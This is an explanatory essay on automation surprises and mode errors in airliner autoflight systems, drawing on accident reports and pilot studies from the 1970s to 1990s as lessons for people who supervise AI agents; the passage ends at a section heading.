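# Automation surprises in aviation and their lessons for overseeing AI agents

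## Flight modes and what pilots and autoflight systems must know

An automation surprise occurs when an automated system acts, or fails to act, contrary to what its operator expected. Aviation researchers have studied these events for decades because an airliner's computers can steer it through nearly all of a normal flight while the pilots supervise. Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, judged the effect of this automation largely positive because it reduced errors caused by fatigue and made navigation more precise. It also introduced a new kind of problem, where every part may work as designed and the aircraft still turns, climbs or slows when the crew did not expect it. Most of these events are a nuisance, but some have contributed to fatal accidents. People who supervise AI agents (AI systems that pursue a goal through several actions of their own, such as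 running code or sending messages) now similarly rely on their own understanding of what a machine is doing.

### The equipment and how a pilot instructs it

The autopilot moves the control surfaces on the wings and tail using motors, called servos, and the circuits that drive them. The flight director uses the aircraft's heading, altitude and airspeed, and the goal the pilot has selected, to calculate how far the nose should rise or fall (pitch) and how steeply the wings should bank (roll). It displays the result as command bars on the attitude indicator, the instrument that shows the aircraft's nose and wings against the horizon. A pilot can steer by hand to keep the aircraft symbol on the bars, or engage the autopilot, which then follows the same commands. *Automated Flight Control*, a training chapter from the US Federal Aviation Administration, lists confusion between these two arrangements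 as a common error, since pilots sometimes think the autopilot is following the bars when they still need to steer by hand.

The autothrottle sets engine thrust; Airbus calls its version autothrust. The flight management system (FMS) is a computer that stores the route and the aircraft's performance data and can steer the aircraft along the planned path. The autopilot, flight director, autothrottle and FMS together make up the autoflight system. The FAA certification document *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014) uses the term "flight guidance system" for a slightly different grouping that leaves out the FMS's route planning.

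Pilots instruct the autoflight system through two interfaces, which Sarter and Woods (1993) describe in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* for the airliners of their day. Both involve selecting a mode, a setting that determines what the automation controls and which target it follows. The crew uses the control display unit, a keyboard with a small screen, to type in a whole route with its altitudes and speeds. Once the pilot selects the lateral and vertical navigation modes, the FMS follows that route without further input. This suits long stretches that go to plan. For a quick change, such as when a controller near an airport wants the aircraft lower at once, the pilot uses the mode control panel, a row of knobs and buttons, to dial in a single target such as a heading or an altitude, and presses a button to select a mode. Sarter and Woods counted at least five ways of changing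 altitude on the kind of system they studied.

The crew reads the active and armed modes on the flight mode annunciator (FMA), which shows them as short codes. An armed mode has been selected but takes over only when a set condition is met. On the business jets covered by Bombardier's crew manual *Automatic Flight Control System* (2005), the FMA sits above the attitude indicator, with lateral modes on the left and vertical modes on the right. Active modes appear in green on the top line and armed modes in white underneath. When an armed mode takes over, the display described in Garmin's *Flight Director Modes* moves the mode's code to the active field and reverses the colours for ten seconds.

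American certification law, *14 C.F.R. § 25.1329*, requires the cockpit to indicate the current mode, the armed modes and any transitions between modes. The position of a selector switch does not count as an indication. It shows only what someone selected earlier, and the mode may have changed since without anyone touching the panel.

### An ordinary descent, step by step

An aircraft is flying level at 9,000 feet and 250 knots, with autopilot and autothrottle on, when a controller clears it to descend to 5,000 feet. The figures are illustrative and mode names vary between manufacturers, but the sequence follows the FAA chapter and an aircraft operating manual, *TM 1-1510-225-10*.

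Before anyone makes an input, the flight mode annunciator (FMA) shows altitude hold as the active mode. The system has stored a hold altitude of 9,000 feet and a speed of 250 knots. The pilot must believe that the aircraft will stay level until it receives a new instruction.

The pilot now dials 5,000 into the altitude window. The system stores the number, but the aircraft stays at 9,000 feet because altitude hold is still active. Sarter and Woods watched several pilots in a simulator enter new targets without activating a mode to reach them, then wonder why the aircraft did not respond. They had treated the panel like a human copilot, who would start down on hearing "five thousand". The pilot must know that entering the altitude is only half of the instruction, and that the aircraft won't descend until a descent mode is also active.

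Next the pilot selects vertical speed mode and dials a descent of 1,000 feet per minute. The system now has that rate as its active target and 5,000 feet as the altitude at which to stop. On many aircraft, the altitude mode arms automatically at this point. The pilot has to believe both that the aircraft is descending at 1,000 feet per minute and that it will level off, and the armed code on the FMA is evidence that it will level off. Without that code, the descent looks and feels the same until the aircraft descends past 5,000 feet. According to the FAA, failing to arm the altitude mode is the most common error pilots make in climbs and descents.

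Before the aircraft descends to 5,000 feet, a capture mode engages automatically and flies a curve that flattens out towards that altitude. This is an indirect mode change, meaning that the system makes it without the pilot having just commanded it. It cancels vertical speed mode, so the stored rate of 1,000 feet per minute no longer applies. The pilot must expect the descent to slow and must also know not to change the selected altitude during this short phase. The FAA warns that doing so usually cancels the capture, and the aircraft then continues past the altitude originally selected. On many systems, the pilot can set the next altitude in advance once the aircraft has levelled off.

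At 5,000 feet the autopilot switches from capture mode to altitude hold, with 5,000 feet as the new stored altitude. The autothrottle adds thrust to keep 250 knots. In an aircraft without an autothrottle, the pilot must add the thrust. If the pilot forgets, the autopilot keeps raising the nose to hold altitude until the wing stalls. So the pilot must know what the engines are doing as well as the altitude.

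The vertical mode changed three times on the way down, and the pilot commanded one of those changes.

### One speed target, two ways of holding it

Pitch and thrust both affect speed. A pilot who lowers the nose gains speed at the cost of height; a pilot who adds thrust can gain speed while staying on the same path. For an aircraft at constant speed the relation is

vertical speed = V × (T − D) / W

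where V is the airspeed, T the thrust, D the drag and W the weight. Thrust equal to drag gives level flight, and thrust below drag gives a descent. The pitch command can serve the vertical path or the airspeed, but it cannot serve both, as the FAA chapter points out, so thrust has to look after whatever pitch does not.

In the descent above, pitch held the vertical speed and the autothrottle held 250 knots. If drag is a fifteenth of the aircraft's weight, descending at 1,000 feet per minute and 250 knots takes thrust equal to about 40 percent of drag. If the pilot had chosen the mode Airbus calls open descent, the throttles would have gone to idle and pitch would have held the 250 knots. With thrust near zero, the same aircraft descends at about 1,700 feet per minute, a rate the pilot did not select. In both cases the panel shows 250 knots and 5,000 feet.

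The two modes differ more when something disturbs the speed. If the aircraft slows by ten knots in vertical speed mode, the autothrottle adds thrust and the path doesn't change. In open descent, the nose goes down and the aircraft trades height for speed, which is harmless at 20,000 feet but can be fatal close to the ground. Sarter and Woods linked a crash at Bangalore, one of several accidents that made modes a public concern, to an open descent that the crew had not noticed.

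Speed control through pitch can also keep an aircraft level when the pilot expects it to climb. In the aircraft that *TM 1-1510-225-10* covers, a pilot who selects climb mode at reduced power may find the flight director commanding level flight, because the mode aims for a scheduled airspeed and the climb starts only when the aircraft reaches it. In vertical speed mode, if the selected climb rate is more than the engines can sustain, the autopilot will raise the nose towards a stall as it tries to hold that rate. On the Boeing 737-300, a protection guards against such extremes by switching to another mode, but pilots told Sarter and Woods that the switch itself surprised them.

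### Mode error, mode awareness, surprise and failure

A mode error is taking an action that would be right in one mode while the system is in another. Sarter and Woods give the example of a cockpit in which one display is used for both vertical speed and flight path angle. The entries for a 2.5-degree path and a descent of 2,500 feet per minute look almost the same. At 150 knots, a 2.5-degree path means descending at about 660 feet per minute, so a pilot who tries to enter that path in vertical speed mode will descend nearly four times as fast as intended. Sarter and Woods treat mode error as a breakdown between person and machine, since it requires both a person who has lost track of the mode and a device in which the same action has different effects in different modes.

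Researchers first studied mode errors on word processors and similar devices, which do nothing until someone presses a key. An autoflight system keeps acting for hours after its last instruction, so a crew can get into trouble by leaving it alone. Sarter and Woods therefore place more emphasis on mode awareness, which means knowing the automation's current mode and targets and being able to predict what it will do next. Under the University of Dubuque's *Automation Management SOP*, student pilots should be able, at any time during the flight, to state the current mode and the next one to expect, which gives an examiner a way to check their mode awareness.

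Mode awareness differs from knowing where the aircraft is. King (2011), in *General Aviation Training for "Automation Surprise"*, observes that a surprised pilot may understand the state of the aircraft but not the state of the automation. He distinguishes two common forms of surprise: a change that nobody commanded, and a command that produces an unexpected result, such as an autopilot that flies through the altitude it should have captured. Because surprise requires a contradicted expectation, a crew can lose mode awareness without being surprised if the aircraft happens to do what they wanted, and a mode error can stay hidden until its effects become visible.

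In a component failure, by contrast, a part stops working as designed. The categories can overlap. For example, an undetected sensor fault feeds wrong data to a working computer, and the aircraft's response may then surprise the crew. When Trippe and Mauro sorted pilots' reports of surprises, they put failed and frozen components in a separate category. But a surprise can occur without any part failing. According to Trippe and Mauro, a pilot's expectation is wrong because of either wrong information or a wrong mental model, which is the pilot's working understanding of how the system behaves in different situations.

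### What each side has to hold

Sometimes the automation lacks information that the pilots have. One 737 crew told Sarter and Woods about a flight they had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet. Air traffic control had them level off at 29,000, but they never changed the cruise altitude in the FMS. The aircraft then failed to descend at the point where it should have. By the time the pilots had worked out why, they were past that point and the airspeed had dropped from 280 to 190 knots. When they started the descent, the FMS used a rate of 6,000 feet per minute to get back to its planned path, which set off an alert at air traffic control and took the speed up to its maximum limit. This is the crew's own explanation, not the finding of an investigation. If they were right, the equipment followed stored data that no longer matched what the crew intended.

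A shared representation, then, has two directions. The crew needs a model of the system. The system needs data about the aircraft, the world and the crew's intentions, and in place of beliefs it has stored values that somebody or some sensor must keep current. For the crew's side Trippe and Mauro offer a short list. Pilots should know, for each mode,

- what it controls,
- where it gets its data about the aircraft,
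- where it gets its targets,
- what it does when it reaches them.

In vertical speed mode, the answers are pitch, the air data sensors, the vertical speed setting and, in the descent above, a switch to altitude capture. Pilots have to keep these answers current throughout the flight by finding the right displays, paying attention to them and reading them correctly.

Philosophical work on "meaningful human control" led to a similar requirement. The phrase came out of debates about autonomous weapons, where the worry was that machines might do harm for which nobody could properly be held responsible. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven later proposed two conditions for such control. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons, and at least one person who designs or uses it must have a proper technical and moral understanding of it. In *Meaningful human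 control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) tried to turn these conditions into properties that engineers could build. One of their four properties is that humans and AI agents should have "appropriate and mutually compatible representations" of the system and its context. This matters for both conditions, because a machine cannot respond to a human reason that has no counterpart in its data, and a person who cannot predict a machine is poorly placed to answer for it. Their example of a mismatch is a car and a driver that each represent the other as being in control. The group derived the properties through discussion among engineers, philosophers and designers, did not test them by experiment, and left open how much compatibility is enough in a given case.

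The pilot's and the autoflight system's descriptions of the flight can be compatible without being identical, because what each side needs depends on the task. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues ask, for instance, whether an automated car needs only a pedestrian's position and movement or also the person's age and goals. In the descent, the pilot has to expect the capture curve but doesn't need to compute it, and the autoflight system has to store the figure 5,000 without the controller's reason for wanting the aircraft there. These two descriptions share very little, yet each side can act correctly with the other. But in the case of the forgotten cruise altitude, a difference in one number stopped the descent from starting.

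How much of the machinery a pilot's model must contain is disputed. Trippe and Mauro think pilots don't need the intricate engineering details. King is more pessimistic, arguing that in some cases pilots could follow every change of state only by studying the low-level software, and that surprises cannot be eliminated altogether. This is his opinion, and compatibility doesn't require pilots to follow every internal state. But the capture phase lends his view some support, because a rule that applies for a few seconds and changes what a familiar knob does is easy to leave out of a short list.

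## 1972–1990: Early warnings about silent automation

Eastern Air Lines Flight 401, a Lockheed L-1011, crashed in the Everglades near Miami on the night of 29 December 1972, killing 101 of the 176 people aboard. A small rule about what a familiar control does played a part in the crash. The *Aircraft Accident Report* (1973) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency for air accidents, traces the flight's last minutes with the help of a new type of flight recorder that had stored 62 separate measurements.

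### Eastern 401: how altitude hold came off

On the approach to Miami, the green light that confirms the nose wheel is down and locked did not come on. The crew broke off the landing, climbed to 2,000 feet and headed west, and the captain told the first officer to engage the autopilot. Then they turned to the light. The first officer removed the lens assembly but jammed it when he tried to put it back, and the captain sent the second officer below the flight deck to check the wheel by eye.

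The L-1011 autopilot's basic mode, control wheel steering, held the aircraft's pitch and bank until a pilot changed them with light pressure on the control wheel. The crew could add altitude hold to this mode, but pushing or pulling the wheel with 15 pounds of force disengaged altitude hold, and the autopilot went back to holding pitch. The autopilot's engagement lever did not move when this happened, and the crew might get no "CMD DISC" warning. The normal signs of the change were a light going out above the instrument panel and the letters ALT disappearing from each pilot's annunciator.

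At 11:37 p.m. the recorder registered a slight downward jolt, and the aircraft sank about 100 feet. The captain was talking to the second officer at around that time. The NTSB inferred from the timing that he might have leaned on the wheel as he turned and accidentally released altitude hold. The recorded data give firmer evidence that for the last 288 seconds of the flight the autopilot was in control wheel steering and nothing was holding the altitude.

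About 30 seconds after the jolt, a small nose-up correction stopped the sinking. The longer descent began 160 seconds before impact, when thrust fell in several uneven steps. Investigators ruled out the autothrottle because its single motor would have moved all three throttles evenly. The NTSB believed that one or both pilots had pulled the throttles back on purpose, probably because the airspeed was higher than they wanted. Because the autopilot was holding only pitch, the aircraft descended as thrust fell. Altitude hold would have raised the nose to keep the aircraft at 2,000 feet.

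The altitude alert chimed for half a second as the aircraft descended through 1,750 feet, 250 feet below its selected altitude. An amber light normally flashed as well, but Eastern's version suppressed it below 2,500 feet. Nobody on the voice recording mentions the chime. A Miami controller saw 900 feet on his radar display and asked how things were coming along. He knew the display sometimes gave false altitudes for a few sweeps, and the crew calmly replied that they wanted to turn back. Seven seconds before impact, the first officer said, "We did something to the altitude."

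The altimeters and vertical speed indicators had shown the descent throughout, and the NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the crew's failure to monitor them during the last four minutes of flight. It also found that the crew did not know how little force it took to change the aircraft's attitude in control wheel steering. Their training had covered the mode, but Eastern's rules required pilots to fly in other modes, so they had little experience with it. The only pre-impact fault investigators found in the aircraft was a pair of burned-out bulbs in the nose wheel light.

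The computers for the aircraft's two autopilots also released altitude hold at different forces, one at 15 pounds and the other at 20. With the 15-pound system engaged, a push between those figures would have released altitude hold but left ALT showing on the first officer's side. The NTSB believed that the crew was using the other system and dismissed the mismatch as a factor.

### Watching a machine that rarely fails

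In *Flight-Deck Automation* (1980), Earl Wiener of the University of Miami and Renwick Curry of NASA used Eastern 401 as one example of a wider problem. They wrote that autopilots tend to fail so "gracefully" that a crew may not notice until the aircraft is far from where it should be. In one case, the autopilot of a Boeing 707 disengaged at 36,000 feet over the Atlantic, and the aircraft lost 30,000 feet in a spiral before the crew recovered. They wrote that Eastern's autopilot had disengaged too, but the NTSB had found that it was still engaged and steering, so checking only whether it was on would not have revealed the problem.

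They expected more automation despite its drawbacks, partly because of fuel prices. According to one analysis of a large American airline, burning 3 percent less fuel could raise profits by 23 percent. Much of what they wrote about people as monitors took the form of questions, such as whether someone who only watches detects a failure sooner or later than someone who is flying, and whether a monitor needs time to "warm up" before taking over. They guessed that moderately reliable equipment could be the most dangerous, because it works well enough for people to trust it but still fails often enough to catch them unprepared. Crews with unreliable equipment expect trouble and get practice in handling it, and equipment that almost never fails gives them little to detect.

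Wiener and Curry also pointed out that control and monitoring can be automated separately, so a computer can fly while the pilot watches, or the reverse. They credited the ground proximity warning, an alarm that sounds when an aircraft gets dangerously close to the ground, with a dramatic fall in crashes into terrain. But they doubted that adding alarms one by one would work. The Boeing 747 already had 455 warnings and alerts, compared with 188 on the older 707, and a single fault could set off many of them.

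In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made a more general argument, mostly about industrial plants. She observed that designers who think people are unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the tasks nobody knew how to automate. Two of these tasks are watching the machine and taking over when it goes wrong, and automation makes people worse at both.

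She based her argument about monitoring on laboratory studies of vigilance, in which even highly motivated people could not keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. An alarm can replace the person watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. If a computer makes decisions faster than a person and takes more factors into account, the person can't check each decision as it is made and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. She cited an experiment by Ephrath in which a computer's help made overall performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

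Taking over from automation requires skills that fade without practice. It also requires an up-to-date picture of the process, which takes time to build. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time, and probably has to take unusual actions. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, where people rarely need to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

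Some of these findings apply to aviation better than others. Wiener and Curry knew of no accident that investigators had blamed on lost flying skills, though one training manager had doubled the en-route training for first officers moving from the L-1011 to the less automated 707. The half-hour limit does not explain Eastern 401, whose crew lost track of the altitude within minutes because they were busy with something else. Wiener and Curry also cautioned that vigilance experiments mostly tested whether people could spot a simple signal such as a light, while pilots have to combine several readings and reason about them.

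### China Airlines 006 and the case for feedback

Bainbridge had warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by correcting for its effects until the trend is beyond control. In February 1985, China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747, was over the Pacific northwest of San Francisco when its outer right engine lost power. The cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1989) wrote in *The "Problem" of Automation* that the loss of thrust on one side would have swung the aircraft to the right, but the autopilot compensated until it could correct no further. The aircraft then rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it, badly damaged.

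A made-up example shows why the problem was hard to see. Suppose the control wheel at full travel can offset 100 units of roll. The wings stay level whether there are 5 units to offset or 95. At 105, the wheel is at its stop and the remaining 5 units roll the aircraft. Someone watching the wings against the horizon sees no change until the margin is gone. The wheel's position shows the trend throughout, but only to someone who looks at it and knows what it means.

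In another of Norman's cases, a crew caught the problem in time. A three-engined airliner was cruising at 35,000 feet in 1987 when the second officer noticed fuel dropping in a tank he wasn't using. The captain sent him to look at the wing, then saw that the control wheel was cocked to the right. When the first officer switched off the autopilot, the aircraft began to roll. Fuel was pouring out of the wing, and the autopilot had been correcting for the lost weight.

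Norman argued that the fault in such cases was inadequate feedback, not automation itself. He asked readers to imagine a captain who hands over control, once to an autopilot and once to a first officer flying by hand. A first officer who had to keep turning the wheel further would probably mention it, and the captain would look for the reason. The autopilot makes the same correction without alerting the captain. Norman thought designers leave out such feedback partly because the device works without it. A pilot supervising this equipment has to ask "what is it doing now?" and "why did it do that?" and work out the answers alone.

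Donald Norman thought the autopilots of his day had an awkward, intermediate level of intelligence, enough to fly the plane in normal conditions but not enough to handle every abnormality or keep people informed. He argued that designers should make them either simpler or more capable, but admitted that nobody yet knew how to make them more capable. Any competent programmer could write a warning for excessive wheel deflection, but the next problem would involve a different system, and a machine that commented on everything would be as irritating as a back-seat driver.

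### Closer monitoring or flying by hand

One objection is that the crews should have been watching, and the NTSB took this view of Eastern 401. It held that one pilot must monitor the flight at all times. The evidence from that accident supports this view. The instruments were correct, the captain had not made sure that anyone was watching them, and a clearer mode display would have done little for people who were not looking at the panel. But the NTSB also recommended changing the feedback by having the amber altitude light flash below 2,500 feet as well.

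The fuel leak is harder to blame on inattention. Norman conceded that all three crew members could technically have seen the turned wheel, but one of them was alert enough to notice the odd fuel reading. Norman later took part in an informal repeat of the event in a Boeing 727 simulator, where the second officer again missed the wheel's position despite having read the report of the original incident. One informal trial proves little, but it suggests that a diligent crew can miss a cue this weak. China Airlines 006 is less helpful on this question because Norman summarized it in only a few sentences and did not describe what the crew's other instruments showed.

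A pilot flying by hand would have felt the imbalance through the controls, as the first officer did when he disconnected the autopilot. But Wiener and Curry associated manual control with high workload and fatigue, and the Eastern crew had engaged the autopilot to reduce their workload while they dealt with a fault. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in each shift to keep up skills, but that would not help someone notice a slow failure during the rest of the shift.

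Norman's remaining case exposes a weakness in his comparison with a human first officer. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod after its captain became incapacitated on the approach. The first officer made his callouts and got no answer, but this captain rarely answered anyway. Norman's point was that no automation was involved, but the case also shows that a human at the controls can be as silent as an autopilot. In a United Airlines simulator study that Norman cites, captains pretended to be subtly incapacitated during an approach, and a quarter of the aircraft hit the simulated ground. Norman's thought experiment about a talkative first officer assumes a crew whose members expect answers and act when they don't get them.

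Norman later restated his argument in an essay on automated cars, warning that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there", because supervisors learn to be complacent. The essay emphasizes supervisors' habits more than his 1989 paper did, and is closer to Wiener and Curry's worry about fairly reliable equipment.

### What Boeing 757 pilots reported

By then airlines were flying aircraft with far more automation than the L-1011. *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989) reports a three-year study of Boeing 757 crews at two American airlines. The crews described their experiences and opinions of the 757 and compared it with earlier models they had flown. The study focused on training, errors, workload and attitudes to automation. The pilots were generally enthusiastic about flying the 757 but had mixed feelings about how automation affected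 their workload, errors and ability to manage the flight.

In 1990 Wiener reported in *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit* that cockpits built to reduce workload involved less physical work but required a great deal of planning, choosing between alternatives and monitoring. Norman, following Bainbridge, noted that automatic equipment helps most when the task is routine and least when the workload is highest. Researchers call equipment with this pattern clumsy automation. For instance, a late change to the stored route may leave the crew reprogramming the computer just when they are busiest.

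Wiener found that the equipment worked as advertised and was highly reliable, but it created opportunities for new and more serious errors, and many pilots worried about becoming complacent. Because he relied on pilots' own accounts, he could learn about confusion they had noticed but not about false beliefs that had never caused them trouble. To find those beliefs, researchers had to put experienced crews in a simulator and test what they believed, which they began to do around the same time.

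## 1989–1993: Tests of what experienced pilots believed

Wiener had asked Boeing 757 pilots whether they agreed with a series of statements about their aircraft. Among those with more than a year on the 757, about 55 percent agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and about 20 percent agreed that there were modes and features of the flight management system (FMS) they didn't understand. Ratings like these show a problem but don't identify which beliefs are wrong. Sarter and Woods, then at Ohio State University, put the same two statements to Boeing 737-300 pilots and got much the same answers. They also asked the pilots to describe the modes they didn't understand and as many surprises as they could.

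Later work gave another reason not to rely on ratings. *Rethinking Pilot Attitudes toward Automation*, a draft paper, describes a partial repeat of Wiener's survey ten years later, with 562 pilots of Boeing 757s and 767s. The pattern of answers had hardly changed, although these pilots had more experience with automated aircraft. In interviews at another airline, pilots about to learn the Airbus A320 voiced the same concerns whether or not they had flown an automated aircraft before. The draft hypothesizes that surveys partly measure what pilots commonly say about automation, as well as what has happened to them. Accounts of particular events are harder to pick up from colleagues, though the draft suggests that shared ideas also shape how pilots remember incidents.

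### Incidents from the line and from training

Sarter and Woods published their survey in 1992. Of the 887 pilots at one airline who received the questionnaire, 135 replied. They averaged 944 hours on the 737-300. Fifty-four reports concerned data that the FMS rejected. The airline was using three slightly different versions of the software, and the correct way to enter a new altitude restriction depended on the version. The screen showed "Invalid Entry" but did not help pilots find the correct format. Other reports had more to do with how pilots understood the system, including 25 from pilots who could not picture the descent path that the FMS had calculated and 28 about mode changes that nobody had commanded.

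In one frequent example, a pilot enters a lower speed on the FMS's cruise page during cruise, but the descent page keeps the speed someone entered earlier. The aircraft then speeds up at the start of the descent, when the pilot expects it to slow down. The pilot thinks the aircraft has one speed setting, but the FMS stores separate speeds for cruise and descent.

Another crew was on final descent in approach mode, which steers the plane along two radio beams to the runway, the localizer for left and right and the glideslope for height. A controller told them to stay at their current altitude and turn 90 degrees left. They tried to select altitude hold and heading select, but neither mode would engage, so they eventually turned off the whole autoflight system.

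Only 15 percent of the pilots replied, and those with problems to report may have been more likely to reply. The reports are therefore better evidence of what kinds of problems occur than of how often, and Sarter and Woods used them mainly to identify the kinds.

They also observed ten crews training for the 737-300 during fifteen three-hour simulator sessions. The pilots soon mastered the basics, such as finding the right page and entering data in the right format. Later, their mistakes and questions were mostly about how the parts of the system worked together. Many spoke of the mode control panel and the FMS keyboard as separate systems, and "escaped" to the panel when the keyboard work became too complicated. Six of the ten crews paired a pilot who had flown a highly automated aircraft with one who had not, and the newcomer sometimes held back questions for fear of slowing the training.

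### A flight with tests built in

Sarter and Woods turned these problems into tests in a simulator study, published in a NASA report in 1993 and in a journal the following year. Twenty airline pilots each flew a 60-minute scenario from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had line experience on the 737-300 and an average of 1,011 hours in highly automated cockpits. The other six were finishing their training and had no hours in such cockpits. An instructor in the second seat acted as copilot and air traffic controller. An observer sat behind them, introduced failures and recorded each pilot's actions on a sheet that laid out in advance how the flight might go.

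On a normal flight it is hard to tell a pilot who understands the system from one who has memorized the steps, because both press the same buttons. The researchers therefore used probes, which are events or questions where the pilot's response depends on what the pilot believes. They designed the probes to examine different things:

- **Routine skill.** Pilots changed the route, built a holding pattern and set up an instrument approach. Memorized steps are enough for these tasks.
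- **Knowledge of how the system works.** Pilots dealt with situations that the memorized steps didn't cover. For example, the glideslope signal failed during the final descent, and at another point the pilots had to predict what the system would do if they selected too steep a climb.
- **Mode awareness.** Pilots had to keep up with changes in the automation during the flight. In one probe, the instructor pulled on the control column during a climb. This put the autopilot into control wheel steering, similar to the mode that Eastern 401's autopilot was in, and the pilot had to work out whether the aircraft would still level off.

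The researchers asked most of their questions aloud during quiet parts of the flight, without stopping the simulation. They reasoned that pilots questioned in the cockpit have to apply their knowledge to a situation, while pilots questioned elsewhere mostly have to remember it.

The pilots did well on the routine tasks. Fewer than six of the 20 had any difficulty with changing the route, intercepting a course, flying a holding pattern, setting up the approach or entering altitude restrictions.

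### Aborting a takeoff at 40 knots

Just before takeoff, each pilot had to explain how to abort it at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. At the start of the takeoff roll, the pilot presses a button and the autothrottle moves the thrust levers forward to takeoff thrust. The flight mode annunciator (FMA) shows "N1", for the engine fan speed the autothrottle is targeting. At 64 knots the display changes to "THR HOLD" (throttle hold), and from then on the levers stay where the pilot puts them. Before that, if the pilot pulls them back and lets go, the autothrottle pushes them forward again, adding thrust while the pilot is trying to stop. To abort at 40 knots, the pilot has to disconnect the autothrottle first.

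Sixteen of the 20 pilots didn't mention disconnecting the autothrottle. They said they would pull the throttles back, use reverse thrust and brake manually. When the researchers asked directly whether they would also disconnect the autothrottle, three of the sixteen realized they had missed that step. Two others weren't sure and said they would hold the levers back by hand, just in case. The other four of the 20 had disconnected the autothrottle straight away, but one of them thought this was standard procedure and didn't know what would happen otherwise.

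Three pilots knew the rule and applied it, and three knew it but needed a prompt. One gave the right answer without knowing why it was right. The other 13 did not understand how the autothrottle controls a takeoff. Someone who looked only at the first answers would have counted four pilots as competent, while six might have passed a written exam on the autothrottle.

The pilots described an aborted takeoff rather than performing one, so the study can't show whether a pilot with a hand on the levers would feel them move and hold them back. Sarter and Woods doubted it, because a pilot who doesn't expect the levers to move is unlikely to anticipate having to stop them.

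The researchers also asked which codes the pilots expected to see on the FMA during the takeoff roll. Five expected both N1 and THR HOLD, twelve mentioned only one of them, and three could not predict either. Pilots don't watch the FMA continuously, so they need to know when a change is due if they are to look at the right moment. But a pilot who can't name THR HOLD in advance may still recognize it when it appears, so these answers are better evidence of how well pilots anticipate the display than of how well they read it.

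### Leaving the approach mode and losing the glideslope

One probe recreated the problem that the crew in the survey had faced. After the aircraft had captured the localizer and glideslope, the pilots had to say how they would get out of approach mode if a controller gave them a new heading and altitude to avoid traffic. There were three ways to do it:

- press the go-around buttons on the thrust levers,
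- turn off the autopilot and both flight directors,
- retune the navigation radio.

Only three pilots knew all three procedures, and another three knew two. Seven suggested at least one procedure that would work and at least one that would not, and the other seven didn't know any. Six pilots thought they could press the approach button again, and five expected another vertical mode, such as altitude hold, to take over.

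A pilot needs only one method that works, so failing to list all three is not dangerous in itself. The mixed answers are more worrying, because a pilot avoiding a collision may not have time to try a method that fails. The study doesn't show which method these pilots would have tried first.

Some mistakes showed up without anyone questioning the pilots. Eight pilots, five of them experienced, engaged approach mode without first selecting a lower altitude on the panel, and were surprised when the aircraft didn't start descending. Eleven times, pilots entered a new target but forgot to activate a mode. Five of the six newcomers made nine of these mistakes.

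The glideslope signal failed at about 3,000 feet. The glideslope indication and the flight director's command bars disappeared from the main attitude indicator, while the aircraft kept descending at the same rate. A warning flag appeared only on the standby instrument. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking at the display where the symbols had been. An aircraft descending from 3,000 feet at a typical 700 feet per minute reaches the ground in a little over four minutes. Sarter and Woods concluded that removing a symbol may be a poor way to indicate a fault. The crew of Eastern 401 had a similar cue when the letters ALT disappeared from their annunciators. This result is less secure than the others, because the researchers didn't time the pilots' responses and the percentages they give for the follow-up questions fit a group of 13 pilots better than one of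 20.

### Inert knowledge and unnoticed gaps

The three pilots who remembered the autothrottle only when prompted had what psychologists call inert knowledge. They could state a fact but didn't use it when the situation called for it. Sarter and Woods had seen the same thing during training, where a pilot could describe what the autothrottle does in a normal takeoff but had trouble applying this to an aborted one. Teaching these pilots the fact again would not help much, because they need to learn which situations it applies to.

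The other 13 pilots had a gap in their knowledge, and some pilots in the study didn't know that they had such gaps. After the flight, participants made comments such as "I never knew that I did not know this." Sarter and Woods took these comments as one sign that pilots were miscalibrated, meaning that they overestimated how well they understood the FMS. Another sign was that pilots had more trouble in the simulator than the earlier surveys had suggested, though this comparison is loose because the surveys covered other groups of pilots. To measure miscalibration properly, Sarter and Woods would have needed to compare each pilot's confidence with that same pilot's results.

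They had a good explanation for how such gaps could persist through a thousand hours of flying. Suppose a pilot believes that pulling back the levers is always enough to abort a takeoff. Most takeoffs go ahead normally and never test this belief. If the pilot aborts one at 90 knots, the autothrottle is already in throttle hold and the levers stay back, which seems to confirm it. The belief is wrong only for an abort in the few seconds before the aircraft reaches 64 knots.

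Even when a wrong belief leads to a surprise, the pilot sometimes can't tell what was wrong with it. An aircraft may fail to start its descent because the FMS has the wrong cruise altitude, because the pilot hasn't selected a lower altitude on the panel, or because the descent mode isn't active. The information needed to tell these apart is spread over several displays and pages. A busy pilot can select a simpler mode on the panel and get the aircraft down without finding the cause, so the same surprise can happen again. Poor feedback therefore makes the system hard to follow during the flight and hard to learn from afterwards.

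Relying on familiar methods can also hide gaps in pilots' knowledge. In one task, the pilots had to intercept and follow a course leading away from Los Angeles. Thirteen of the 14 experienced pilots preferred a simple radio navigation mode, which takes less input and lets them keep their heads up near the ground. But seven of the 14 had difficulty doing the task with the FMS's lateral navigation mode, as did all six newcomers. The FMS always flies towards a waypoint, so to follow a course leading away from one, the pilot has to create an artificial waypoint further along the course. The experienced pilots' preference was sensible, but it meant they rarely had to learn this.

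Line experience made a major difference in only three tasks. One was using the FMS for this course. Another was explaining how to program an unplanned descent from cruise, which all 14 experienced pilots could do but only one of the six newcomers could. The third was a question about the effect of too steep a climb, which nine of the 14 experienced pilots and none of the newcomers answered correctly. Experience made much less difference to their knowledge of the aborted takeoff or the approach mode, which pilots seldom have to test on an ordinary flight.

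### How far the results can be trusted

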